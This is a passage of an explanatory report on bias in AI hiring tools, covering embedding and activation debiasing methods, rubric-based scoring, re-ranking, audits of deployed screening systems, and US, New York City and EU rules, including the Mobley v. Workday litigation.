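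Stronger edits can also make a model less accurate. *DSO* (2025) presents a method for training edits to reduce associations between gender and occupation. In Qwen-2.5-7B VL, which processes images as well as text, the strongest edit nearly eliminated the tendency to follow stereotypes but lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on questions with a clear answer. A weaker edit reduced bias without lowering accuracy.

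There is very little evidence about how editing activations affects generated text. *It's How You Ask* (2026) includes a small test in which researchers moved a model's activations along a direction associated with gendered language. Small shifts towards language associated with women produced coherent but more hedged writing, while large shifts made the text incoherent. The researchers judged the results by reading examples, and the test did not involve résumés. Huijzer and Chen tried fairness instructions on summaries, but reported results only for decisions because the summaries showed so little bias to begin with.

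No published study appears to have tested whether editing activations makes professional summaries fairer. Researchers could generate summaries for Ana and Andrew Torres with and without the edit, then check which achievements each summary includes and whether it says the applicant "ran" or "supported" the payroll team. They would also need to run each version several times to measure how much the summaries vary by chance. An edit that made both summaries equally vague would reduce the difference between them without helping either applicant.

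## Can embeddings and ranked lists be corrected?

Embeddings and ranked lists can be only partly corrected. Developers can remove much of the information about gender from an embedding, but a classifier can often recover some of it from what remains. In a 2026 experiment on university admissions, replacing embeddings with scores on stated criteria worked better than trying to correct the embeddings. An employer can also reorder a finished list so that each group gets a set share of places, but this means treating candidates differently because of their group.

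### Removing a gender direction

Researchers first tried to correct the older word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied embeddings trained on Google News. The occupations most associated with "she" included nurse, receptionist and bookkeeper, while those most associated with "he" included captain, architect and financier. The researchers warned that a search engine using such embeddings could rank John's web page above Mary's in a search for computer science students, even if the pages were identical except for the names.

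Their remedy uses a gender direction, g, which has a length of 1 and points from "she" towards "he". The edit subtracts each word's component along g:

w′ = w − (w · g)g

Karvonen and Marks later made a similar edit to chat models' activations, but set the component to a midpoint between the groups instead of zero.

Suppose "he" is (0.5, 1, 1) and "she" is (−0.5, 1, 1). The difference is (1, 0, 0), so this is g. If "bookkeeper" is (−2, 4, 3), its component along g is −2, and the edit gives:

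(−2, 4, 3) − (−2) × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 4, 3)

Before the edit, multiplying the entries of "bookkeeper" by the matching entries of "she" and adding the results gives 8, while doing the same with "he" gives 6. After the edit, both sums are 7, so "bookkeeper" is equally close to each pronoun. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not apply the edit to words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen" and "brother".

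### What the edit leaves behind

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected that this hides the bias without removing it, because words that shared a stereotype stay close to each other. Suppose "receptionist" is (−3, 3, 4) and "captain" is (3, 4, −3). The edit changes them to (0, 3, 4) and (0, 4, −3). No occupation now leans towards either pronoun, but "bookkeeper" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to "receptionist" and only 0.28 to "captain". Anyone who knows that "receptionist" used to lean towards "she" can guess that "bookkeeper" did too.

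Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that leaned most towards each gender before the edit and used a program to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. After the edit, the clusters still matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. A classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words correctly labelled 89% of another 4,000 after the edit, down from 98%. The figures would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary.

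They warned that a résumé classifier could therefore learn to favour men by using words associated with men, even if the embeddings no longer linked those words to "he", but they did not test one.

### Newer erasure methods

*LEACE* (2023) introduced an edit that makes the average embedding of each group identical while changing the embeddings as little as possible. The edit rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the group, and reverses the rescaling. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The edit mathematically guarantees that no such classifier can use the embeddings to predict the group better than a constant guess.

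More flexible classifiers may still identify gender after the edit. Suppose one of the edited numbers is always −2 or 2 for women and −1 or 1 for men. Both groups average 0, but the size of the number identifies every applicant's gender.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that the guarantee covers only the data used to calculate the edit, so it may not hold for new applicants. Groups can also have equal averages overall while differing within each occupation. This invented example shows the average of one number in the embeddings of 100 women and 100 men:

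| | Nurses | Engineers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 (80 people) | 7 (20 people) | 3 |
| Men | −1 (20 people) | 4 (80 people) | 3 |

The overall averages are equal, but an employer ranking only engineers would still have embeddings that differ by gender.

He and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable when gender and occupation are related. Suppose an edit gave women and men the same average within each occupation, n for nurses and e for engineers. Equal overall averages would then require:

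0.8n + 0.2e = 0.2n + 0.8e

This is true only if n = e, and then the average no longer distinguishes nurses from engineers. The researchers propose equalising averages within each category instead. They tested this on embeddings of face photographs and chest X-rays, so the size of the problem in résumés is still unknown.

### Replacing embeddings with stated criteria

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested corrections on a current document embedding model. Like older screening software, the systems it studied learn from past human evaluations and can copy the evaluators' prejudices.

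The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, including résumés, essays, transcripts and reference letters. Admissions officers had scored each applicant from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct, then made biased copies by raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points, with b between 0 and 2.5. They trained models to predict the biased scores and examined the 20% of applicants that each model ranked highest.

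A model given embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large could identify applicants' gender almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%. AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so guessing would give 50%.

The researchers then made male and female versions of the same applications. They derived a formula for the average difference in predicted score, male minus female:

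difference = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The −0.64 is a small, imprecisely estimated preference for the female version that appeared even without added bias. The 0.91 is how much switching versions changed the estimated probability that the applicant was a man. The male version scores 1.18 points higher when b is 1 and 3.91 points higher when b is 2.5. At 2.5, the top 20% contained almost no women.

A rubric embedding replaces the numbers in an ordinary embedding with scores on stated criteria. Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to list 396 criteria, such as grades in microeconomics, time spent in different sectors and the strength of a referee's endorsement. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored every application on each criterion, and a statistical model learned how much weight to give each score. The criteria left out gender, and a model trying to predict gender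 from the scores reached an AUC of only 61.7%.

At every level of added bias, swapping the applicant's gender barely changed the rubric models' predictions. They also selected the most gender-balanced groups and those with the highest original scores. Other corrections did less well:

- Removing names, pronouns and other gendered words before computing the embeddings still allowed a model to predict gender with an AUC of 81.3%, so it could still learn the bias.
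- Making the embeddings uncorrelated with gender left moderate bias and selected applicants with lower original scores.
- Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions passed the paired test by design, but selected substantially fewer women and weaker applicants than the rubric did.

Removing all information about gender from embeddings also prevents a system from reflecting real differences in qualifications between the men and women who apply. If 50 men and 50 women apply and 15 of the best 20 applicants are women, a system that selects 20 people using such embeddings would choose about 10 women on average.

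Models with full embeddings predicted the biased scores better, while rubric models predicted the original scores better. An employer that chose whichever model best reproduced its past decisions could therefore choose the more biased one.

The test probably favoured the rubric, which the researchers based on the same guide that the admissions officers used for scoring. However, the rubric models also selected students with better grades when the outcome was performance in first-year quantitative courses. Language models could introduce bias when scoring the criteria. Most scores hardly changed with the applicant's gender, but a few changed detectably.

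A rubric can't correct for past evaluators overvaluing something it includes. When Isley and colleagues rewarded applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the rubric models still passed the paired test. But as the reward grew, the models selected weaker applicants, who were eventually weaker than those selected with ordinary embeddings.

Only eight of the 396 criteria came from résumés, while 335 came from transcripts. An employer would need to write and test different criteria for each kind of job. For a payroll accountant, these might include the number of staff on the payroll and experience with particular software. Ana and Andrew Torres should receive the same scores on both.

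### When equal callback rates mislead

An employer that trains a model on past decisions can also try to correct the training data. A common method is to delete examples at random until every group has the same callback rate. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) tested this method on data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in the United States. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 but only 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The economists had made the résumés comparable, so the callback rates should have been equal.

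Sariola and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, neither of them a language model, to predict callbacks and selected the top 16% of applicants. They measured fairness with the false positive rate, which is the share of applicants labelled as rejections that the classifier selects. But those labels came from employers who had discriminated. The researchers' invented example shows how correcting the labels can change the result:

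| Labels | Younger applicants | Older applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' decisions | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 10 points |
| Corrected decisions | 45 of 120 (37.5%) | 5 of 80 (6.25%) | 31.25 points |

The classifier selects the same people in both rows. The correction relabels 20 younger applicants who shouldn't have received a callback and 20 older applicants who should have.

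The researchers looked for labels to correct in the real data by estimating each applicant's chance of a callback as a younger and as an older person. They changed labels where age seemed decisive until younger and older applicants had the same callback rate.

Deleting training examples made one classifier favour older applicants by 3.1 points when measured against the employers' labels. Measured against corrected labels, the same classifier favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points, and the other classifier, a neural network, favoured them by 9.5 points. Deletion balances the totals without correcting individual decisions, so an older applicant whom an employer rejected because of age can remain in the data as an example of someone to reject. Training the first classifier on corrected labels reduced its gap to 1.7 points.

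This last result is less convincing because the researchers used the same procedure to correct the training data and the test data. The published steps also select the older applicants who would have gained least from being younger, which is the opposite of the stated aim and may be a misprint. The exact figures are therefore uncertain. A simpler check, which doesn't depend on the labels, would be to compare the share of each age group that the classifier selects.

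### Eightfold's test of its own model

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine general models with Match Score, a model that the hiring software company Eightfold trained on hiring data. All the researchers work at Eightfold, so the company was evaluating its own product.

The study used about 10,000 real applications from 2023 and 2024, with names, locations and contact details removed. An application counted as successful if it led to an outcome such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. AUC is the chance that a model scores a successful application above an unsuccessful one. For the impact ratios, applicants counted as selected if they reached the model's median score. The table gives the lowest ratio for each kind of group.

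| Model | AUC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

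Anzenberg and colleagues prompted the general models not to judge candidates by race, gender or other protected characteristics, but the models' selection rates were still unequal. Hiding names can't explain Match Score's better ratios, because every model received the same masked résumés. The researchers mention built-in safeguards against bias but don't describe them in enough detail to show what made the difference.

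The low racial ratios don't necessarily mean a large gap between Black and white applicants. GPT-4o selected 59.3% of Native American and Alaska Native applicants and 76.6% of Asian applicants, which gives its ratio of 0.774. It selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.96.

The applicants may also have differed in their qualifications or the jobs they applied for, so these ratios don't show how a model would score the same person under another name.

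Match Score's advantage in accuracy needs an independent test too. The applications came from Eightfold's own audit data, so recruiters may have seen the Match Scores when deciding whom to advance. If they followed those scores, Match Score would look more accurate than it is. Past hiring decisions may also contain bias, as the callback data in Sariola and colleagues' study did.

### Reordering a finished list

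Re-ranking leaves a model's scores alone and changes the order of the list so that group shares meet a target. Suppose half of the qualified applicants for a job are women and the employer wants its shortlist to reflect this. One rule is that the first k places must include at least k/2 women and k/2 men, rounded down. The employer will interview four people:

| Candidate | Similarity to job post | Original rank | New rank |
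|---|---|---|---|
| Brian | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | 0.90 | 2 | 3 |
| David | 0.88 | 3 | Not selected |
| Ana | 0.87 | 4 | 2 |
| Edward | 0.86 | 5 | Not selected |
| Fiona | 0.84 | 6 | 4 |

Brian keeps first place because the rule sets no minimum there. The first two places must include a woman, so Ana moves up to second. Carl has the highest remaining score and takes third. The first four places must include two women, so Fiona gets the last interview instead of David. The average similarity of the shortlist falls only from 0.89 to 0.88.

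In 2019, engineers at LinkedIn published a method of this kind for the company's recruiter search tool. It set targets from the shares of men and women among the members who matched a search, then kept the number of each between a minimum and a maximum as it filled each place in the list. Recruiters therefore saw a list that reflected the gender mix of the matching candidates, which wasn't necessarily even.

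Whether David has been treated unfairly depends partly on why he scored higher than Fiona. If women's names lowered similarity scores by 0.04, Fiona would have tied with him without that penalty. If names had no effect, his résumé matched the job post better. A paired-résumé test can show whether names affected the scores, which the list alone can't.

Re-ranking also can't correct arbitrary differences between people in the same group. If a missing line break moved Fiona above a better-qualified woman, as can happen with fragile embedding models, re-ranking would keep them in that order.

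The main legal objection to re-ranking is that it uses a person's group to decide whether they get an opportunity. Isley and colleagues warn that even removing gender from embeddings might count as illegal "balancing" in the United States, because it makes selection rates more equal. They also cite court decisions that may support a different view. Re-ranking seems more open to this objection because it uses each candidate's gender directly.

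The ethical objection is similar, since David loses an interview because he is a man. A defender could reply that he may also have ranked higher because he is a man. But if a paired test shows that names lower women's scores, the employer can remove the names before computing the embeddings. This would correct Fiona's score without using anyone's gender, although proxies elsewhere in her résumé could still lower it.

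## What have audits of hiring systems in use found, and what does the law require?

The largest independent study of a hiring system in use found that it disadvantaged Black applicants in about one in ten positions and Asian applicants in about one in twenty. The pooled results for all positions looked acceptable under the usual American guideline. The system scored people on computer games and did not use a language model. US law still lets applicants challenge practices that exclude one group more than another, but President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing that part of the law. New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, but the audits report group averages, which don't show instability.

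### Four million applications to 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real applications to clients of pymetrics, a hiring software company. Pymetrics gave the researchers records of 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company had no power to edit or veto the research.

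The algorithms used applicants' results from 12 or 16 online games, not their résumés. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the relevant role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The researchers treated anyone below 0.5 as rejected, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters couldn't read them all. They didn't know whom the employers hired.

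A position shows adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. The last column of the table gives the share of positions that met both conditions, after a correction for the number of positions tested.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
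| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

The positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.87% of all applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, reports 26% as a share of applicants, but in the paper it is a share of applications.

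If Black applicants for these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-recommended group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have led to a recommendation. The average gap was therefore about 29 percentage points, compared with about 6 in the pooled figures.

The cause of these gaps is unclear. The games contained no names, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it. The models learned from current staff, so they may have favoured ways of playing that were more common in groups the employer already hired. The researchers did not test this. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 did, so they expect their total to be an underestimate.

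### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Financial analyst | 120 of 300 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 1.05 |

Black applicants do worse in both jobs but better overall, because most of them applied for the job with the higher recommendation rate.

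Opposite biases can also cancel out across jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, gave the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She said this was roughly the pattern the researchers found (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). But the published figures suggest that strong opposite biases were not the main reason, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

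Dilution probably matters more, because a gap of 29 points in 26% of applications averages about 7.5 points across all of them. With a rate of 58.3% for white applicants, the smaller gap alone would give a pooled ratio of 0.87, which is above the threshold. Even grouping the positions by occupation revealed the problem only for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering.

### Rejection from every position

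Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation at all. If each application had failed independently with the average probability of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%:

0.418⁴ = 0.031

Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's rejection rate. The share of applicants rejected every time was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten. Part of the reason may be that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them repeatedly.

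Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with Kline and colleagues' experiment on large employers, where rejections by different companies were statistically independent. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious résumés to be equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate employers would reject some of the same people even without shared software. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they can't say how much of the agreement came from using one vendor.

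### What carries over to language models

The pymetrics percentages don't measure how often language models disadvantage a group when they summarise or rank people. But in any screening system, combining results across jobs can hide gaps within individual jobs. In the *PNAS* study of models that write and score résumés, for example, opposite gender gaps in different occupations nearly cancelled out. An audit of a language model should therefore report results for each job that has enough applicants for a reliable figure.

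The results on repeated rejection apply less directly to language models. Pymetrics's algorithms always gave the same score for the same input, whereas a chat model may give an applicant a different score on another run or with another employer's prompt. Still, several employers may well use the same language model, and in the simulation by Bone and colleagues, ten different models rejected many of the same applicants.

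### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age (if they are 40 or older) or disability. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without sufficient justification. In a race or sex case, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative with less disparate impact.

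If an employer's software rejected Ana Torres because she has a woman's name, that would resemble disparate treatment. Rejecting everyone with a break in employment could be disparate impact if it excluded far more women than men. These categories fit language models imperfectly, because disparate treatment usually requires intent, and a model can respond to a name without anyone intending it to.

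The four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, is a rough test for disparate impact. It treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of a problem. Bommasani and colleagues combined it with a test of statistical significance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate. If a system advances 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the impact ratio is 0.7 and z is 2.06, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. With 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio is the same but z is only 1.46, so the difference could be due to chance.

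A ratio on either side of 0.8 doesn't prove whether an employer broke the law. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B accepted about 40.5% of white applicants and 43.5% of Black applicants with matching records. The ratio of those rates is 0.93, above the threshold, yet the paired-résumé test shows a clear preference for Black applicants. Federal law also protects white applicants and men, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that members of majority groups don't face a higher standard of proof.

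Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact from AI. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves.

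### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of some automated hiring tools. Mayuga (2025), the head of the city agency that enforces the law, told the City Council that employers may not use a covered tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day.

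The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio or require the audit to cover age or disability. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human decision. It also covers only simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. A language model that writes a prose summary for a recruiter therefore probably falls outside the law, even if the summary determines who gets an interview.

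Even a perfect audit under this law would miss changes in individual results that leave each group's pass rate the same. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. An auditor then replaces every name with another from the same group. Among the men, 20 who had passed now fail and 20 who had failed now pass, and the same happens among the women. The impact ratio is 1 both times, although the result has changed for 40% of applicants. The auditor could detect this only by changing names or rerunning the model and comparing each applicant's results, which the law doesn't require.

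Pooling data is another weakness. In an example from the city's guidance, a vendor gives an auditor data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that all the data appear to be merged before the ratios are calculated, which could hide a gap in a particular job.

*Null Compliance* (2024) found published audits for only 18 of 391 employers. This doesn't show that the others broke the law, because outsiders can't tell which of them use a covered tool.

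In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the agency. The agency had received very few complaints, and *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the agency hadn't checked whether its complaints system was working. So the low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

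### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells screening software to employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using the software and that none hired him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let part of the case continue. Employers remain liable for their own decisions, but the court held that anti-discrimination law could also apply to Workday because it carried out screening that employers would otherwise do themselves.

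On 6 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims about age under federal law, as HR Dive (2026) reports. Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately, which Lin refused later that year, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June, Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law could apply even to people who lived and sought jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens people out using proxies for disability and illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Reuters in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it. Maatman, Brown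 and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that California law can make a vendor directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

These rulings decide which claims can proceed, and none finds that Workday's software discriminated. Workday denies that it did, and says its tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them rigorously. The plaintiffs haven't been able to examine those tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results.

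The court has not made a final decision on whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join a collective claim about age, and more than 15,000 have done so. The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject the classes and break up the age group, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

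Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It says employers choose whether to switch these features on, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data didn't include it. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This similarity is weak evidence that the features make no difference, since most applications to any employer end that way. A useful comparison would need to show how often similar applicants advanced with and without the feature.

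One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a résumé with a job posting, as an embedding model does when it ranks applicants. But the rulings don't depend on how the software works, so they could matter equally for vendors whose products use language models.

### Rules in other states

California has had specific rules for automated hiring tools since October 2025. They confirm that the state's existing discrimination law covers such tools, require employers to keep related records for four years, and make evidence of bias testing relevant in court. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to notify applicants before using technology to replace, or largely replace, human decisions about hiring.

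Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. In May 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law that mainly requires notice and explanations and applies from January 2027.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also disclose their use of AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules for doing so. Connecticut will require similar notices from October 2027. Cunningham and Witt explain that employers there won't be able to defend themselves by blaming the software, but that courts may consider whether they tested it for bias.

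### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates are high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, check training data for likely biases, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system, monitor how it works, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

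The Act doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. It exempts some tools that only prepare material for a human assessment from its high-risk category, but never tools that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. A model whose résumé summary assesses how well Ana Torres suits a payroll job would therefore probably count as high-risk.
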